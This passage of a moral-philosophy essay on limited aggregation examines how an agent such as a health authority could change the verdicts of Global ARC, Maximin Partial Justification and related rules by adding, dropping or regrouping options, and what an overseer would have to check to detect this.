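Mann concludes that relaxing Global ARC's test of relevance would not fix the problem, because under any global test a claim must count against every alternative or against none. The figures support this. For the headaches to count when the options include one death, the threshold would have to fall to 0.001. But then the headaches would also count in a choice between only A and C, where they would outweigh the death by 100,000 to 100.

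Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight might instead fade gradually as the gap between it and its strongest competitor grows, reaching zero only at the cut-off. Mann thinks the arguments against global relevance apply to this model too. That seems right in principle, though the fading would make some manipulations harder. C′ has one injury fewer than B′, which lowers its total by 10, but its headaches add 100,000 at full weight. If the injuries kept their full weight, each headache would have to lose more than 99.99% of its own before B′ won, so an added claim that halved the weight of the headaches would not change the verdict. This is because the two totals are so far apart. An agent choosing between options with closer totals would need a much smaller reduction.

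Tomlin's Principle of Addition does not rule out this kind of manipulation. In Steuwer's statement of it, adding a claim to a group cannot make saving that group less choiceworthy. But the agent has created a separate option without adding anybody to B′ or C′. A rule could satisfy the principle for every pair of groups and still change its verdict between B′ and C′ when the new option becomes available.

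Pairwise relevance does stop this addition. If an option beats every other, then under Maximin Partial Justification a new option can displace it only by beating it. (Under Brown's rule, a tie may be enough to make other options permissible too.) The dying person's option loses to C′ by 100 to 9,990, so C′ remains the choice. This shortens the search for additions, since an overseer can ignore any new option that loses to the current winner. Under Global ARC, the overseer can't ignore these options, because a new option may lose to everything on the menu and still change the result.

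Unused rescues can still change the verdict under Maximin Partial Justification. Suppose the agent starts with {B, C}, where it must cure the headaches, and adds an option that helps one person with a claim of strength *s*. The new option beats C if *s* is above 20, and B beats the new option if *s* is below 1,000. Between these values, the three options form a cycle in which B scores 1,000, the new option scores *s* and C scores 0, so the agent must prevent the injuries. This range is derived from Mann's definition, and Global ARC gives the same one for this menu. Under Brown's rule, the new option also creates a cycle, so the agent may prevent the injuries but doesn't have to.

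Here the headache sufferers have less to complain about than with B′ and C′. The agent could really have saved the dying person, and most people attracted to limited aggregation think B is the right choice when all three options are available. The sufferers could complain only that the agent did not intend to save anybody and acquired the option just to shut them out, but none of the rules takes the agent's reasons into account.

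### Options that disappear on the way

In the best-known example of a removed option in this literature, the option is removed by accident. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, discusses this example, which Norcross published in 2008. An agent can save one life, prevent 1,000 people from losing both arms, or prevent 1,000,000 people from breaking a leg. Losing both arms is relevant to death, and a broken leg is relevant to losing both arms but not to death. The thousand outweigh the one, and the million outweigh the thousand.

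Suppose that the agent may choose any of the three options and sets off to save the life. A tree then falls and blocks the way to the people who are about to break a leg. Only the one life and the thousand pairs of arms are left, and between those two the agent must choose the arms. So it has to turn round and leave the dying person because it lost an option it had no plans to take. Norcross calls this an "unpalatable consequence" and takes it as a reason to give up the idea of relevance.

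The example depends on a permissive rule such as Brown's. Under Global ARC or Maximin Partial Justification, the agent would have been heading for the thousand people from the beginning, so the tree would have made no difference. But these rules give a troubling verdict if the tree instead blocks the way to the dying person. The agent was never going to save that person's life, and is already on its way to prevent a thousand people from losing their arms. Once nobody can save the life, the broken legs count against the lost arms, and a million people's broken legs outweigh a thousand people's lost arms. The agent must therefore turn round and abandon the thousand people, just as the loss of A from {A, B, C} makes it abandon the injured people for the headaches.

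David Lefkowitz tried to answer Norcross by removing the third option from consideration. On his account, being able to prevent a harm gives an agent a reason to prevent it and a second reason to leave irrelevant harms out of deliberation. The agent therefore excludes the broken legs because of the threatened death, and compares one life with a thousand pairs of arms. Kelleher points out that the thousand pairs of arms should then give the agent a reason to keep the broken legs in deliberation, since broken legs are relevant to them. Lefkowitz does not explain why the reason to exclude the broken legs outweighs the reason to keep them.

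Even if Lefkowitz could explain this, the explanation would cover only one of the two trees. On that explanation, losing the broken-legs option is harmless because the agent was already ignoring it. But the agent was ignoring it because they could prevent a death, and they lose that reason when the other tree blocks the way to the dying person.

### Why some removal always reverses the choice

Each rule is vulnerable to some tree for the same reason. In a cycle of three options, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Suppose a rule selects X, which beats Y and loses to Z. Removing Y leaves only X and Z, and Z beats X, so any rule that keeps the pairwise verdicts now requires Z. This happens however the rule selected X, so refining the method for choosing from the cycle cannot prevent it.

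| Option selected from {A, B, C} | Unchosen option to delete | New choice | Who loses the agent's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: save one life | C | B | The dying person |
| B: prevent 100 injuries | A | C | The 100 people facing injury |
| C: cure 1,000,000 headaches | B | A | The headache sufferers |

Global ARC and Maximin Partial Justification belong in the second row, and Mann's discarded rule, which compares margins of defeat, belongs in the third. Brown's rule permits all three options, and each of the three deletions takes away the permission to choose one of them, so all three deletions matter. Norcross's tree is the deletion in the first row.

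The argument extends to larger menus. Suppose the agent chooses X, but would choose Z if X and Z were the only options. If the other options are removed one at a time, the agent must end up choosing Z, so removing an option it was not going to choose must at some point change its choice. If X beats every other option, removing others never changes the choice under a rule that always selects such an option. An overseer can therefore start by checking whether any option on the menu would beat the agent's choice head-to-head. If none would, removing other options won't change the choice under Maximin Partial Justification or the transitive closure rule.

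Deleting one option may be enough to change the verdict, even on a large menu. From Mann's five options, the agent should choose B+, although it loses to both C and C+. Deleting B or C does not change this. The agent was not going to choose A, which saves one person, but deleting it makes C+ beat every remaining option. Two million people are then cured of headaches, while 200 suffer serious injuries that only A's presence on the menu had prevented.

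This makes it hard to say exactly what has gone wrong when an agent deletes A from {A, B, C}. The injured people lose the agent's help, but they were never entitled to be put before a million headaches. Limited aggregation favours C in a choice between B and C, and only the dying person's claim kept the headaches from counting. If A disappears by accident, one could say that the injured people have only lost a lucky advantage. But if the agent removed A on purpose, they can complain that it manipulated the choice against them, though perhaps not that C is the wrong choice between B and C.

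The dying person has a stronger complaint, which the rules cannot take into account. Once A is gone, this person dies whatever the agent does, and so no longer has a claim. The agent can then cure the headaches without having to weigh the dying person's claim, although it could have saved that person's life a short time before. Steuwer's veto also disappears, since a person may veto counting weaker claims only if counting them would prevent their own rescue. After the removal, the dying person can't be rescued however the claims are counted.

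Kelleher defends such reversals with an example about betting. Anne has beaten Bill in all 1,000 of their Scrabble games, Bill has beaten Clara in all of theirs, and Clara has beaten Anne in all of theirs. The three meet in a tournament final, and you have promised an uncle to place the wisest bet you can. You have no reason to favour any of them, so you draw a name from a hat and get Anne. Then the organisers disqualify Bill. You should now bet on Clara, because she always beats Anne, even though you were not going to bet on Bill. Kelleher sees nothing strange in this and concludes that a permissible option may become impermissible when an unchosen option is removed.

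Kelleher also cites Hausman's observation that transitivity, strictly speaking, concerns preferences over a single set of alternatives and does not settle how preferences over one set should relate to preferences over another. This weakens the charge of inconsistency, because an agent does not violate transitivity just by choosing B from one menu and C from a smaller one.

I think the Scrabble example succeeds against the charge that reversals are absurd in themselves.

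But it becomes less comfortable if the bettor can get players disqualified. Reporting Bill would make Clara the wisest bet, removing Anne would make it Bill, and removing Clara would make it Anne. The bettor could make any of the three the wisest bet available, so the uncle's only instruction wouldn't limit the bettor at all. The two cases also differ because Bill's absence changes Anne's chances of winning, which is what the bet is about, while the dying person's absence doesn't change what the injured people or the headache sufferers stand to gain.

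### Destroying an option, letting it lapse and not looking for it

Norcross's tree falls by chance, but the rules would give the same verdict if the agent had cut it down. Their only input is the menu of options, which is the same either way. An agent can also remove options in less conspicuous ways.

Suppose a health authority could fund a treatment for a fatal disease (A), an operation that prevents serious injuries (B) or a headache remedy (C). A might be missing from its options because it cancelled its contract with the only supplier, let the contract expire, or never asked whether such a treatment existed. In each case only B and C remain, and any rule that keeps the pairwise verdicts requires the authority to fund the headache remedy. The people with the fatal disease lose their claims, and the people facing injury lose the protection that depended on those claims.

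Many people would judge the cancellation more harshly than the lapse, because they think it worse to destroy a means of rescue than to let one lapse. That may be a sound judgement about the authority's conduct, but rules that start from a finished menu cannot take it into account. The lapse is also easier to defend, because under Global ARC and Maximin Partial Justification the authority was going to fund B anyway, and it is ordinarily sensible not to pay to keep open an option one does not intend to use.

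An added option can provide the same cover. Suppose the authority begins with {A, C}, where it must fund A, the life-saving treatment. Dropping A then would plainly be abandoning people it has a duty to save. If it first develops B, it must fund B instead, and A becomes an option it was not going to choose. It can then let A lapse as a matter of routine, after which it must fund C. Maximin Partial Justification prevents any addition from making C permissible while A remains, but adding B only has to make A look dispensable.

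Failing to search is the hardest of the three to detect. Cancelled and expired contracts leave records, so an overseer can compare the menu before and after. An option that nobody looked for was never on the menu, so the comparison shows no change, and the overseer has to ask what a reasonable search would have found. That question often has no precise answer, because searching takes time and money and every agent has to stop at some point. If finding a treatment would have taken longer than the patients had to live, the authority did not deprive them of anything by failing to look.

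When the agent stops searching can nevertheless decide who gets help. Suppose that A, B and C can all be found, and that the agent stops after finding two. Each pair has a different winner, so the agent can reach any of the three outcomes while following the pairwise verdicts exactly. To do this, it needs only some idea of what it is likely to find. For example, an authority that commissions studies of minor ailments and none of fatal diseases can predict fairly well which kinds of treatment it will find.

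Requiring a longer search would not always protect the person with the most at stake. An agent that has found A and C may find B if it keeps looking. Under Brown's rule, it is then allowed to let the person die and cure the headaches. Under Global ARC or Maximin Partial Justification, it must prevent the hundred injuries, which defenders of limited aggregation would accept as a good reason for not saving the one life. So whether a longer search helps or harms the dying person depends on both the rule and what the agent finds.

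## Checking how the design of options changes the claims themselves

So far, each option has helped different people, but real options can help the same person to different degrees. One treatment may cure a patient, another may leave the patient disabled, and doing nothing may mean death. The strength of the patient's claim to the cure then depends on whether the agent compares the cure with disability or with death. The alternative used for comparison is called the baseline. Because baselines come from the available options, an agent that designs its own options can change people's claims to one option by changing the others.

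### Measuring from the worst outcome

Mann raises this problem for Global ARC, which needs one set of claims for the whole menu. On the scale in these examples, death is 0, full health is 100 and a headache costs 1. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. (On the looser threshold of 0.005, a headache on this scale would count against a death.) The agent can save one patient's life or cure a million headaches, and it has to save the patient. It then adds a disaster in which everyone dies:

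| Option | Patient | Each of the million |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 100 | 99 |
| Headache cure | 0 | 100 |
| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

If the agent measures each claim from the person's lowest possible level, the disaster changes the claims of the million. Under the headache cure, each of them now has a claim of strength 100, up from 1. Under the rescue, each has a claim of 99, where before they had none. All these claims count, and they add up to 100,000,000 for the headache cure and, with the patient's own claim, 99,000,100 for the rescue, so the agent must cure the headaches and let the patient die.

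If the agent chooses the cure over the rescue, a million people still gain 1 each and one person still loses 100. But each headache is now the last hundredth of a claim that is too strong to discard, so the agent adds up headaches against a life after all. Even 101 headache sufferers are enough to favor the cure, with totals of 10,100 for the cure and 10,099 for the rescue.

The agent may not have to create the disaster. If a health authority also keeps the headache sufferers alive with insulin, it could stop the supply, though nobody would normally list this as an option. With this baseline, whether the authority must save the patient depends on which options it lists.

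A defender of Global ARC could accept the new verdict by arguing that the million now have much more at stake, since they would die without help. Mann answers that the agent still has to explain why it chose the cure over the rescue, and it can cite only the headaches. This reply seems decisive, because defenders of limited aggregation reject the same explanation when the disaster is not one of the options.

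One could instead discard, before measuring claims, any option that is worse than another option for somebody and better for nobody. This removes the disaster, but Mann restores it by adding one survivor, who has a headache under the rescue and the cure but is in full health under the disaster. The disaster is now better for somebody, so it remains an option and the agent must again cure the headaches. The survivor's claim has a strength of only 1 and doesn't count. An agent could therefore get a catastrophic option past this filter by adding a remedy for one person's headache to that option, and it would never have to provide the remedy.

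### Dividing a rescue into small steps

Another baseline is the person's next-highest possible level. Someone who could die, live with a headache or be perfectly well then has two claims to perfect health: a claim of 99 to live with a headache rather than die, and a claim of 1 to be rid of the headache. This baseline gives the right answer in the disaster case, because the headache claims are separate again and too weak to count.

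But the agent can now break up a strong claim by adding partial rescues. In Mann's example, it can leave the patient at any whole-number level from 1 to 100, or let the patient die and cure the million headaches. Full rescue now satisfies a hundred claims of strength 1, and the headache cure satisfies a million such claims. The claims are all equally strong, so they all count, and curing the headaches wins by 1,000,000 to 100.

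The agent doesn't need so many steps. With a threshold of a fifth, a headache counts against any claim of up to 5, so nineteen partial rescues, spaced five units apart, are enough. A hospital that can vary the dose of a drug may already have these options. If the claims of the badly off get extra weight, the patient's claim to the first step up from death might be too strong for headaches to count against it, but Mann points out that the agent could make the steps near the bottom smaller.

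All the partial rescues are worse for the patient than full rescue and no better for anyone else, so the filter that removed the disaster would remove them too. But the survivor trick also works here. If each partial rescue is cheaper and leaves enough money to cure one more person's headache, each is better for someone, so the filter keeps it.

### Measuring from the best outcome

Brown measures harms instead of claims satisfied. A person suffers a harm under an option if they could have been better off, and its size is the gap between their level under that option and their highest possible level. The agent then minimises the sum of relevant harms. This handles the disaster case: under the rescue, the only harms are headaches, which don't count against a death. But Mann gives an example in which an unchosen option inflates a trivial difference between the other two:

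| Option | One patient | Each of a million others | Harm to the patient | Harm to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the million | 9.99999 | 100 | 90.00001 | 0 |
| Help the patient slightly | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Cure the patient | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without the cure, the agent would protect the million, because the patient has only a hundred-thousandth of a unit at stake and each of the others has 10. The cure would kill a million people, and the agent never considers carrying it out, but once it is available, the patient suffers a harm of about 90 under both of the other options. The others' harms of 10 are too small to count against a harm that large, so only the patient's harm remains. It is 90.00001 if the agent protects the million and 90 if it helps the patient slightly. The agent must therefore help the patient slightly, and a million people each lose a tenth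 of their health.

The example works only if the threshold is above about 0.11. With a lower threshold, the agent could get the same result by making the loss to each of the million smaller. If the threshold were 0.005, a loss of 0.4 each would be too small to count.

Mann doubts that any baseline for the whole menu would avoid such cases, and takes this as a further reason to compare options only in pairs. A person can have at most two levels of well-being in a pair, so the agent doesn't need to choose a baseline. The headaches then count as headaches when the agent compares the rescue with the cure, and as part of a life when it compares either with the disaster. In each case so far, one option beats every other option in pairs, and most people would choose it.

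### What an unused option does to a complaint

Other philosophers think the full set of options should affect the strength of a person's claim. Otsuka (2017) argues in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off* that a person's complaint about being worse off than they could have been is weaker if they could also have been even worse off. Harney and Khawaja (2022) call this the Weakening View in *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets*, and extend it so that a further loss strengthens a complaint.

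In Harney and Khawaja's first example, an agent has two drugs to divide between Ann and Beth. If Ann gets the better drug, she lives to 70 and Beth to 50. If Beth gets it, she lives to 60 and Ann to 50. Ann has 20 years at stake and Beth has 10, so Ann has the stronger claim. For simplicity, Harney and Khawaja assume that the agent should satisfy the strongest individual claim. Now suppose Beth can safely take both drugs, in which case she lives to 65 and Ann to 40. This option weakens Ann's complaint about getting the worse drug, because she could have had no drug at all, and strengthens Beth's, because she has lost two chances of a longer life.

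Otsuka does not specify how far a gain weakens a complaint. If the agent subtracts a fraction *k* of Ann's 10-year gain from her complaint and adds the same fraction of Beth's 15-year loss to Beth's complaint, Beth's becomes the stronger when *k* exceeds 0.4. An agent that wanted to give Beth the better drug might then only have to show that it could have given her both.

Harney and Khawaja reject this approach. One of their objections is that it treats gains as important enough to weaken complaints but not to give anyone a claim in favour of an option. On their own Combining View, a person has a claim for or against an option in comparison with each alternative, equal to the difference in well-being. Adding these up gives the person's overall claim for or against that option. The two views come apart in this case:

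| Option | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | 70 | 50 |
| Favour Beth | 50 | 70 |
| Spare option | 50 | 45 |

Without the spare option, Ann and Beth have equal claims. If the agent adds it, the Weakening View favours Ann, because Beth would have done even worse under the spare option and so has less to complain about if the agent chooses the option that favours Ann. The Combining View favours Beth, because her overall claim to the option that favours her is 20 + 25 = 45, while Ann's claim to hers is 20 + 20 = 40.

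Harney and Khawaja see the appeal of both verdicts. Perhaps Beth should be content that she avoided the worst, or perhaps she deserves more concern because she faced the greater threat. Either way, an agent that knows which view it must follow can break the tie as it likes by giving itself the power to make Ann or Beth worse off. It can also overturn a clear verdict. If Beth would reach only 68 under the option that favours her, Ann has the stronger claim at first, by 20 to 18. After the agent adds the spare option, Beth's claim is stronger under the Combining View, by 41 to 40.

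The Weakening View seems more open to abuse when nobody has a competing claim. In another of Harney and Khawaja's cases, Ann could be at 70, 50 or 1. At 50, she can complain that she has lost 20 compared with the best option, but she has gained 49 compared with the worst, so her complaint may disappear entirely. An agent that wanted to leave her at 50 for some other reason would benefit from a terrible alternative to point to. One could cap the weakening so that some complaint always remains, but Harney and Khawaja reply that the complaint could still become very weak. On their view, Ann's overall claim to be at 70 is 20 + 69 = 89, and her overall claim to be at 50 is 49 − 20 = 29.

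The Combining View has its own weakness: the number of options affects the strength of claims. Harney and Khawaja describe a choice in which Ann is at 90 and Beth at 85 in one option, and Ann is at 10 and Beth at 90 in another. With only these two options, Ann's claim wins by 80 to 5. But the choice also includes 98 options in which Beth is at 85 and someone else exists instead of Ann. Each adds 5 to Beth's claim to be at 90, bringing it to 495. Sixteen of them would have been enough for Beth's claim to exceed Ann's.

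Their remedy is to multiply each person's pairwise claims by a factor that shrinks as the number of options in which the person exists grows. They don't specify the factor, but the 0.5 they mention for a hundred options would still leave Beth with a claim of 247.5. The factor would have to be below about 0.16 to protect Ann. Discounting also makes no difference when everyone exists in the same number of options, as Harney and Khawaja note, because it shrinks all the claims equally. The spare option would therefore still change the result in Beth's favour.

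An agent can also add an option in which Beth never exists. Suppose Ann would be at 50 under this option and, as before, the other two options each put one of them at 70 and the other at 50. Both views then favour Ann. On Otsuka's view, Beth's complaint loses most of its weight because she is better off existing than not. On the Combining View, Beth's claim stays at 20, but Ann's doubles to 40. If Ann did not exist under the added option either, the Combining View would leave both claims at 20.

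### Which worse alternatives may count

Otsuka anticipates part of this problem by arguing that a worse alternative weakens a complaint only if it is a "genuine moral option", one that the agent could reasonably consider choosing. For example, an agent that leaves Beth at 50 when she could have been at 70 can't tell her to be grateful that it did not enslave and torture her.

This condition is stronger than a filter that removes options that are better for nobody. In Mann's cases, it would exclude the disaster even if someone survived it, because no reasonable agent would let a million people die to cure one headache. It would also exclude the cure that kills a million people, and the option that leaves Ann at 1 for no reason. So it blocks the crudest manipulations, in which the agent strengthens or weakens a claim with a pointless threat.

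But an agent can make a harmful option reasonable by attaching a large enough benefit to it. Otsuka considers a variation on the menu with the spare option. Ann's and Beth's levels stay the same, but a third person, Cathy, exists only under the spare option. If Cathy would be at 10, the agent should ignore that option. If her level were high enough, the option might become genuine, and it would then weaken Beth's complaint. Otsuka is not sure that any level would be high enough, because Ann and Beth would both lose for the sake of someone who would otherwise never exist. There is less doubt if the benefit goes to people who would exist anyway. Harney and Khawaja suggest adding people to their examples to make every option genuine, and a manipulative agent could do the same.

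Suppose that the disaster would also save 980,000 other people, who die under both the rescue and the headache cure. A reasonable agent could consider saving 980,000 people instead of a million, even if doing so would be wrong. Measured from each person's lowest level, the totals are 99,000,100 for the rescue, 100,000,000 for the headache cure and 98,000,000 for the disaster. The agent must therefore cure the headaches and let the patient die, even though the condition is satisfied. To get this result, the agent needs only a way to send its supplies somewhere else.

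Comparing options in pairs gives the right answer here, because the rescue beats both alternatives. But if the disaster would save 999,000 other people, it beats the rescue by 99,900,000 to 99,000,100, because those it saves have no headaches. The rescue still beats the headache cure, and the cure beats the disaster, so the three options form a cycle. The headaches don't count against the patient's life, so the partial justification for the cure is 0, compared with 99,000,100 for the rescue and 99,900,000 for the disaster. Under Maximin Partial Justification, the agent must choose the disaster, which saves fewer lives than either of the other options. This follows from Mann's five steps, although Mann does not discuss such a case.

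### Deciding who belongs with whom

An agent with only two options can still change the claims that count by changing who is in each group. In a case from Tomlin, the agent adds equal claims to both sides. With the strengths from the earlier examples and the threshold of 0.005, it runs like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death: 100 | 12 injuries: 120 | Group 2 |
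| With 300 headaches added to each | 100 + 30 = 130 | 120 + 0 = 120 | Group 1 |

The headaches in Group 1 count because they compete with injuries, while those in Group 2 don't because they compete with a death. More than 200 headaches in Group 1 are enough to change the verdict, and the agent couldn't change it back by adding a billion headaches to Group 2. Even if it gave Group 2 a billion ailments four times as bad as a headache, they would still be too weak to count against the death.

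Tomlin calls this "moral alchemy", and argues that respect for the dying person cannot justify it. The agent was already going to let that person die to prevent the injuries, which was not disrespectful, and it is hard to see how also curing headaches would make it so. The manipulation would also be easy to miss, since an authority that attached the same minor benefit to two rival programmes would seem to treat them even-handedly. Maximin Partial Justification does not prevent this, because it compares two options by the same method.

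One could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group. Equal claims then count equally, but adding a dying person to a group can make the agent abandon it. Suppose a lifeboat crew can cure 2,000 headaches or prevent 12 injuries, and is heading for the headache sufferers because their claims total 200, against 120 for the injuries. The crew then learns that someone with the headache sufferers is dying. The headaches are now too weak by comparison to count, which leaves only the dying person's claim of 100 against the 120 for the injuries, so the crew has to turn the boat round.

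Tomlin also tries passing relevance from one claim to another, so that if one headache counts, all headaches do. This solves both of the cases above but allows a manipulation that seems worse than either. Suppose the agent must choose between saving one life and curing a million headaches. It adds the cure of one more headache to the option of saving the life. That headache competes only with other headaches, so it counts, and now all the others do too. Together they outweigh the life by 100,000 to 100.

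If a rule instead passes on irrelevance, so that a headache that doesn't count in one place counts nowhere, the agent may again abandon a group because a dying person has joined it. Tomlin fears that no such rule can both treat equal claims equally and ensure that a group never loses by gaining a claim. This argument would not apply to a threshold that stayed fixed whatever the competing claims were.

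In healthcare, the agent often creates the competing groups itself. Tomlin imagines a hospital trust with $1 million, two patients who need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The trust could pay for both operations or all the pills, but it could also pay for one operation and half the pills, and it could help any two people in the example together. If it presents the choice as one between all the operations and all the pills, it has already decided who competes with whom.

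### Merging and splitting decisions

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) presents a dilemma for all views that limit aggregation. James Hart restates and replies to it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Hart's version uses four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims of one kind balance one claim of the next more serious kind, and lost fingers count against everything except death. These assumptions fit strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, if a claim counts against another only when it is at least a quarter as strong.

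The first half of the dilemma concerns additions, as in the case Steuwer adapts from Horton. In Hart's sharper version, a hospital chooses a ward with one dying patient over a ward with 1,000 people about to lose a finger. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five people about to lose a limb join the second. On views that match the limbs with the death, the fingers then outweigh the paraplegia. The hospital would have to switch to the second ward, even though more people joined the first and their claims are stronger.

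Hart considers this devastating and thinks defenders of limited aggregation should give up any view that implies it. Hart argues that Steuwer's view, even with its veto, is open to a version of the same objection. Voorhoeve's rule also seems to fail the test, at least on Mann's reading. In Tomlin's case, Group 2 can lose as a result of adding a billion headache claims to its side while Group 1 adds only 300.

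The second half concerns merging. Suppose the hospital faces two separate decisions, each between two wards. In the first, it can save a dying patient or five limbs, and it saves the limbs. In the second, it can prevent 100 cases of paraplegia or save 1,000 fingers, and it saves the fingers. If administrators merge the two losing wards into one and the two winning wards into another, the fingers are now weighed against a death and no longer count, so the merged ward of previous losers wins.

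Hart shows that no view that limits aggregation can avoid this. If the same four groups are paired differently, with the death against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs, the death and the paraplegia win. If two winners always stayed winners when merged, each merged ward would have to beat the other.

Hart replies that two winners may not win when combined. A football team with better individual players can lose to one whose players work well together, and claims likewise affect one another when some determine whether others count. Hart proposes comparing claims by matching each with the relevant competing claim closest to it in strength. In the merged wards, this matches the limbs with the paraplegia, leaving nothing to outweigh the death. The same principle prevents Tomlin's manipulation, because the added headaches cancel one another and the injuries still outweigh the death.

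But an agent that can merge or split decisions still has a great deal of control. With the strengths above, three ways of arranging the same choices give three different results:

| Arrangement | Whom the agent helps |
|---|---|
| Two separate decisions | 5 people losing a limb, 1,000 losing a finger |
| One decision between the merged wards | 1 dying person, 100 facing paraplegia |
| One decision among all four combinations, under Maximin Partial Justification | 5 people losing a limb, 100 facing paraplegia |

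The last row follows from Mann's rule. The four combinations form a cycle, and the one that helps the people facing paraplegia and the loss of a limb has the highest score, 400.

Horton illustrates the arbitrariness with an example in which each decision has its own pair of buttons, and the agent can press one in each pair. If its arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, it seems to face two decisions, and if they are slightly longer it faces one. Whom it saves would then depend on its arm span. Hart answers that arm span is irrelevant, because pressing a button in one pair leaves the agent free to press either button in the other. The agent should treat the decisions as one only if a choice in one restricts the other, as it would if the buttons shared a wire, so that saving the limbs made it impossible to prevent the paraplegia.

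This is a good answer to Horton. It also prevents an agent from changing the verdict merely by describing two independent decisions as one. But an agent that designs its own options may be able to make the decisions really restrict each other, as installing the wire would. A hospital could do this by signing a contract with a supplier that sells two treatments only as a package. Hart's test covers how the hospital should choose once it has signed, but not whether it may sign in order to change whom it has to help.

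Horton raises a related objection about series of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, traces it to a conflict between limited aggregation and certain principles for choices made over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with intuitions about parity and cyclical preferences. If Wu is right, limited aggregation survives the objection. But a defender who gives up these principles needs another reason to object when an agent reaches, through a series of choices, a result it could not have chosen all at once.

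A budget can produce such a result without any unusual contract. In another of Tomlin's examples, a trust with $1 million could save one life for $500,000, prevent 40 severe impairments for $25,000 each, or prevent 10,000 mild ones for $100 each. Ten severe impairments outweigh a death and ten mild ones outweigh a severe one, but mild impairments don't count against a death. Suppose the trust takes the strongest claim first and asks whether the same money would do more good for people with relevant claims. It spends $500,000 on preventing 20 severe impairments instead of saving the life, and sets the dying patient's claim aside. It then compares the remaining severe impairments with the mild ones, and spends the other $500,000 on preventing 5,000 mild ones. That second $500,000 could have saved the life, and in a direct choice between saving the life and preventing the mild impairments, the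 trust would have had to save the life.

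## Working out whether the agent would choose to shape its menu

The dying patient could lose without anyone at the hospital trust wanting that, but another agent might aim for such a result. So an overseer who finds a menu change that alters the verdict has to ask whether this particular agent would make it. That depends on the agent's goals and how far ahead it looks.

### An outside goal

The more familiar motive for shaping the menu is a goal that the rule is supposed to restrain. Suppose a health authority wants to fund a headache remedy because the manufacturer is a large local employer. It can save one life (A), prevent a hundred serious injuries (B) or cure a million headaches (C). The claims have their original strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1, and the threshold is still 0.005. Global ARC requires the authority to choose B. The authority obeys the rule whenever it picks from a menu,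 but thinks it is free to decide which options are on the menu.

To predict what such an agent will do, an overseer can work out what the rule would require after each change the agent could make, and then see which result best suits the agent's goal. Here, dropping A leads to C, dropping B leads to A, and leaving the menu alone leads to B. The authority prefers C and can reach any of the three results without breaking the rule, so only the cost could stop it from dropping A. It will cancel the contract for the life-saving treatment if that costs less than it would pay to have the remedy funded.

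This method requires the overseer to know the agent's goal, since an authority that wanted the publicity of saving a life would drop B instead. Even an agent with no outside goal, which cares only about following the rule, can have a reason to change its menu.

### A motive that comes from the rule

Suppose the authority has no stake in the remedy and only wants to do what Global ARC requires. All three options are available, but before it can fund any of them, it has to decide whether to renew its contract for the life-saving treatment. It can't change its menu in any other way. If it renews, it will later choose from {A, B, C} and fund B; otherwise, it will choose from {B, C} and fund C.

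An authority that foresees this is in effect choosing between preventing the injuries and curing the headaches. The dying person dies either way, so they have no claim that would exclude the headaches from this comparison. The headaches outweigh the injuries, so the rule requires the authority to let the contract lapse.

This follows from the definition of Global ARC. Maximin Partial Justification gives the same result, because it selects the same options from these menus. Under the transitive closure rule, the result depends on which of the three permissible options the authority expects to choose if it renews. If it expects to prevent the injuries, it has the same reason to drop A. If it expects to save the life, it compares A with C and renews.

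Here the authority applies the rule one stage earlier than usual, to the decision about the contract. It isn't trying to escape the rule, and an overseer who examined its aims would find only an intention to apply it.

But the motive can easily disappear. If the authority could also fund the life-saving treatment on the day it decides about the contract, saving the life would already be one of the results open to it. The headaches would then be too weak to count, and the rule would require the authority to renew the contract and go on to prevent the injuries. The same happens if the authority has the power to drop B, since dropping B would commit it to saving the life. So an agent with more control over its menu can have less reason to misuse that control. An overseer who took away the power to drop B but left the power to drop A would create the motive.

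The rule also doesn't motivate every manipulation that it allows. In the earlier choice between preventing 1,000 injuries and preventing 999 while also curing a million headaches, an agent could exclude the headaches by adding a rescue that it won't carry out. But it would need a goal besides following Global ARC to do so. An agent guided by Global ARC alone would compare the two results, find that the person needing rescue dies under both, and prefer the one that includes the headache cures. If the rescue were already on the menu, this agent would remove it, and so arrive at the option that Mann thinks is right anyway.

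### Creating an option and then dropping another

Now suppose the authority starts with only A and C. It can develop B, and if it does, it can then drop A before deciding what to fund. If it never develops B, it must save the life. The result depends on how it reasons about its own later choices:

| How the authority reasons | Does it create B? | Does it then drop A? | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
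| Looks one step ahead | Yes, because B beats A | Yes, because C beats B | C: headaches |
| Looks all the way ahead | No, because creating B would end in C, and A beats C | Does not arise | A: the one life |
| Ranks whole plans | Yes, because B wins among A, B and C | No | B: injuries |

These results also follow from Global ARC. The authority that looks one step ahead considers only what it would fund from the next menu, so each change looks like an improvement, and neither the dying person nor the injured people are protected.

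An authority that looks all the way ahead works backwards from its last choice. With only B and C left, it would fund C, so with all three available it would drop A. Creating B would therefore lead it to fund headache relief, so it doesn't create B and saves the dying person. The rule would have put the hundred people facing injury first if all three options had been available together. They go without help because the authority knows it would not keep A.

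But full foresight is not a general safeguard. An authority with the same foresight let the contract lapse when B was on the menu from the start. The authority saves the life in one case and cures the headaches in the other, and the only difference is whether somebody had already developed B.

The authority that ranks whole plans applies the rule to A, B and C together, as results it could bring about, and picks B. This prevents the injuries, as most defenders of limited aggregation would want. But the authority doesn't need A to carry out this plan. If it lets A lapse for that reason and then ranks the remaining plans, B and C, afresh, it switches to C. To prevent the injuries, it must either keep A available without intending to use it or stick to its plan after A has gone.

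### Money pumps

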